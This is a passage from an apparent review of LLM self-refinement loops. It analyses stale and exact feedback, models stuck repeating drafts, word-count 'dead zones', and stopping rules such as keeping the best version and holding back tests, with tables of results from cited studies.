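| Neutral text of similar length | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Failure report from the wrong program | – | 12 | – | 34 |

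In one task, the program had to encrypt a message by shifting letters of the alphabet. The wrong version shifted them by 12 places and the correct version by 4. When the smaller model received the correct version with the old failure report, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs.

Sinopoli and colleagues treat a reading that arrives too late as lost. Here an old reading did more harm than no reading, because the model acted on it as if it were current. Part of the damage to the larger model's programs came from the extra text in the prompt, since neutral text also led it to break 17 correct programs. Gao and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint of the exact program with each test result and ignoring the result if the program has changed.

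The table also shows that current results did not make the larger model better at repairing wrong programs, but did stop it from breaking some correct ones. The verify-first prompt had a similar effect without any outside information.

### When exact feedback is not enough

Unlike a Kalman filter, which can always use a reading, a model revising a draft may receive a perfect measurement and fail to act on it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requirements that a simple program can check. Some tasks specified an exact number of words and certain phrases to keep. Others required particular words in particular positions, or a set number of sentences with either limits on their length or forbidden words. After every draft, the program listed all remaining violations, such as how many words to add or remove. Each of 19 models attempted 480 tasks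 of each type, with up to eight revisions per task.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

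The best models almost always succeeded, so exact feedback can be enough on tasks like these. Size alone did not determine the result, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than several much larger ones. Starting from the same drafts, it reached the exact length 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other open models.

To find out why, the researchers gave ten models the same texts and asked them to add or remove different numbers of words. Some models consistently changed the length too little, and Qwen3 32B could remove too many words but add too few. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for any request between removing 10 words and adding 20.

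Engineers would call this a dead zone in the actuator, the part of a control system that carries out the command, such as a room heater. Suppose a paragraph is 40 words too long and each revision removes half of the excess. After six revisions, the excess is less than one word. But if the model doesn't act on requests to remove 10 words or fewer, the excess falls to 20, then to 10, and stays there no matter how often the checker reports it.

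Most failed runs got stuck. Between 79% and 90% of them, depending on the type of task, repeated an earlier draft exactly. About half of the failures on the first two types of task, and 71% on sentence rules, ended with three identical drafts in a row. These runs had reached a fixed point even though the model had a correct list of the draft's faults.

The researchers then deleted the earlier conversation from some stuck runs, keeping only the task, the current draft and its list of violations. On the length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B stopped repeating its drafts 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more often. But final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely. So the history contributes to the problem, but deleting it is not a reliable fix.

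*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on reasoning and knowledge, with up to ten chances to correct themselves. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and explained what had gone wrong. A filter hid the final answer if the explanation revealed it.

Detailed explanations helped a great deal. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then accuracy levelled off. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the accuracy the researchers calculated for a model that used all the feedback correctly. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options they had already been told were wrong.

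The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the test and the version, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures rest on few problems, since AIME has only 30. Poor feedback accounted for most of the other errors. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding those already tried raised accuracy but did not close the gap. The models' confidence, the length of the reasoning and the familiarity of the subject did not explain the failure to use feedback.

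If the model used each reading successfully with probability s, independently of the others, the effective measurement rate would be p·s. With g = 1.1 and s = 60%, readings would have to arrive at 29% of steps instead of 17%. This estimate is too optimistic because the failures are not independent. A model that has failed to use the same correction four times will probably fail a fifth time. Control engineers call a part of the state uncontrollable if no available input can change it, and extra measurements do not help with such a part.

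### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, but this wastes money on easy tasks and can cut off hard ones too early, according to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026). The paper proposes stopping when successive drafts mean nearly the same, measured by the distance between numerical representations of them. Wu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 polish scientific abstracts, suggest stopping when several rounds in a row change little of the text. Either rule would also stop the loop if the draft had settled but was still wrong.

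Such rules may also fail to stop a loop that is achieving nothing. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, GPT-4o replaced about 30% of the distinct words in its own instructions in a typical round, although no failure had shown that they needed to change. The instructions stayed about the same length, so the model was mostly swapping old terms for new ones.

With an outside score, the developer can compare the expected gain from another round with its cost. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, analysed a loop that always keeps the best version so far. In their experiments, the score x runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the program fails its tests and otherwise depends on its speed and use of memory. If a score of 1 is worth β and a round costs c, the value of the best policy with k rounds completed is

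V_k(x) = max( β·x, −c + average of V_{k+1}(next score) )

The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of continuing. Three models each revised programs for 50 tasks over ten rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and the expected gain shrank as the score rose. Because the kept score never falls, a round that is not worth its cost now will not become worthwhile later. So the rule reduces to running another round only while

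β × (expected rise in the score) > c

For Claude Haiku 4.5, a round cost about $0.01. If a perfect program is worth $0.20 more than a failing one, another round is worth running only when it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.05. The developer has to estimate that rise from earlier runs on similar tasks.

Keeping the best version matters as much as choosing when to stop. When Gao and colleagues forced the 7-billion-parameter model to revise programs three times with current test results, 82% were correct after the first revision and 69% after the third. But 85% had been correct at some point, so a loop that returned its latest version would have discarded some correct programs.

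They also replayed 900 of these runs, with various kinds of test information, under different stopping rules. When the model decided when it was finished, the loop accepted almost every program, and 29.5% of the accepted ones were wrong. When the program also had to pass the visible tests, the loop accepted 80%, of which 2.4% were wrong. With further tests that the model never saw, it accepted 78% and none was wrong, although with only 30 tasks the true error rate could still be several per cent. The stricter rules also returned more correct programs, because the loop kept revising some that the model would have submitted too early.

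Jha's 212 programs that passed every visible test show that such figures depend on the tests. A loop that repeatedly selects the version that scores best on one set of tests also tends to overestimate how good that version is, as in the loops that rewrote their own instructions. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) treats when to stop and which version to return as linked problems, both to be settled by repeated comparisons on validation tasks. A developer can also hold back some tests until the end and use them only once.

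A guard that blocks bad revisions can also reject an intermediate version that would have led to a correct program. In a new experiment, Gao and colleagues let the model replace a program only if the new version passed additional tests. Starting from 135 correct programs, the loop broke none with the guard and 13 without it. Starting from wrong programs, it repaired 93 with the guard and 100 without it. Neither difference was conclusive.

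When more computation is available, another round of self-critique is often a poor use of it. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, about half of the possible gain came by the second attempt. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* recommends using further computation for independent answers or outside verification instead.

If an outside check still finds faults, an exact repeat of an earlier draft is a particularly useful sign that the loop is stuck. In the exact-length tasks, runs that had repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed in the remaining four, even after adjusting for how far they were from the target. Switching to a different reviser may then be better than another attempt by the same one. Llama 3.1 8B brought 85% of GLM-4's first drafts to the right length, compared with 8% for GLM-4 itself, but nobody has tested whether switching works as well on drafts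 that are already stuck.
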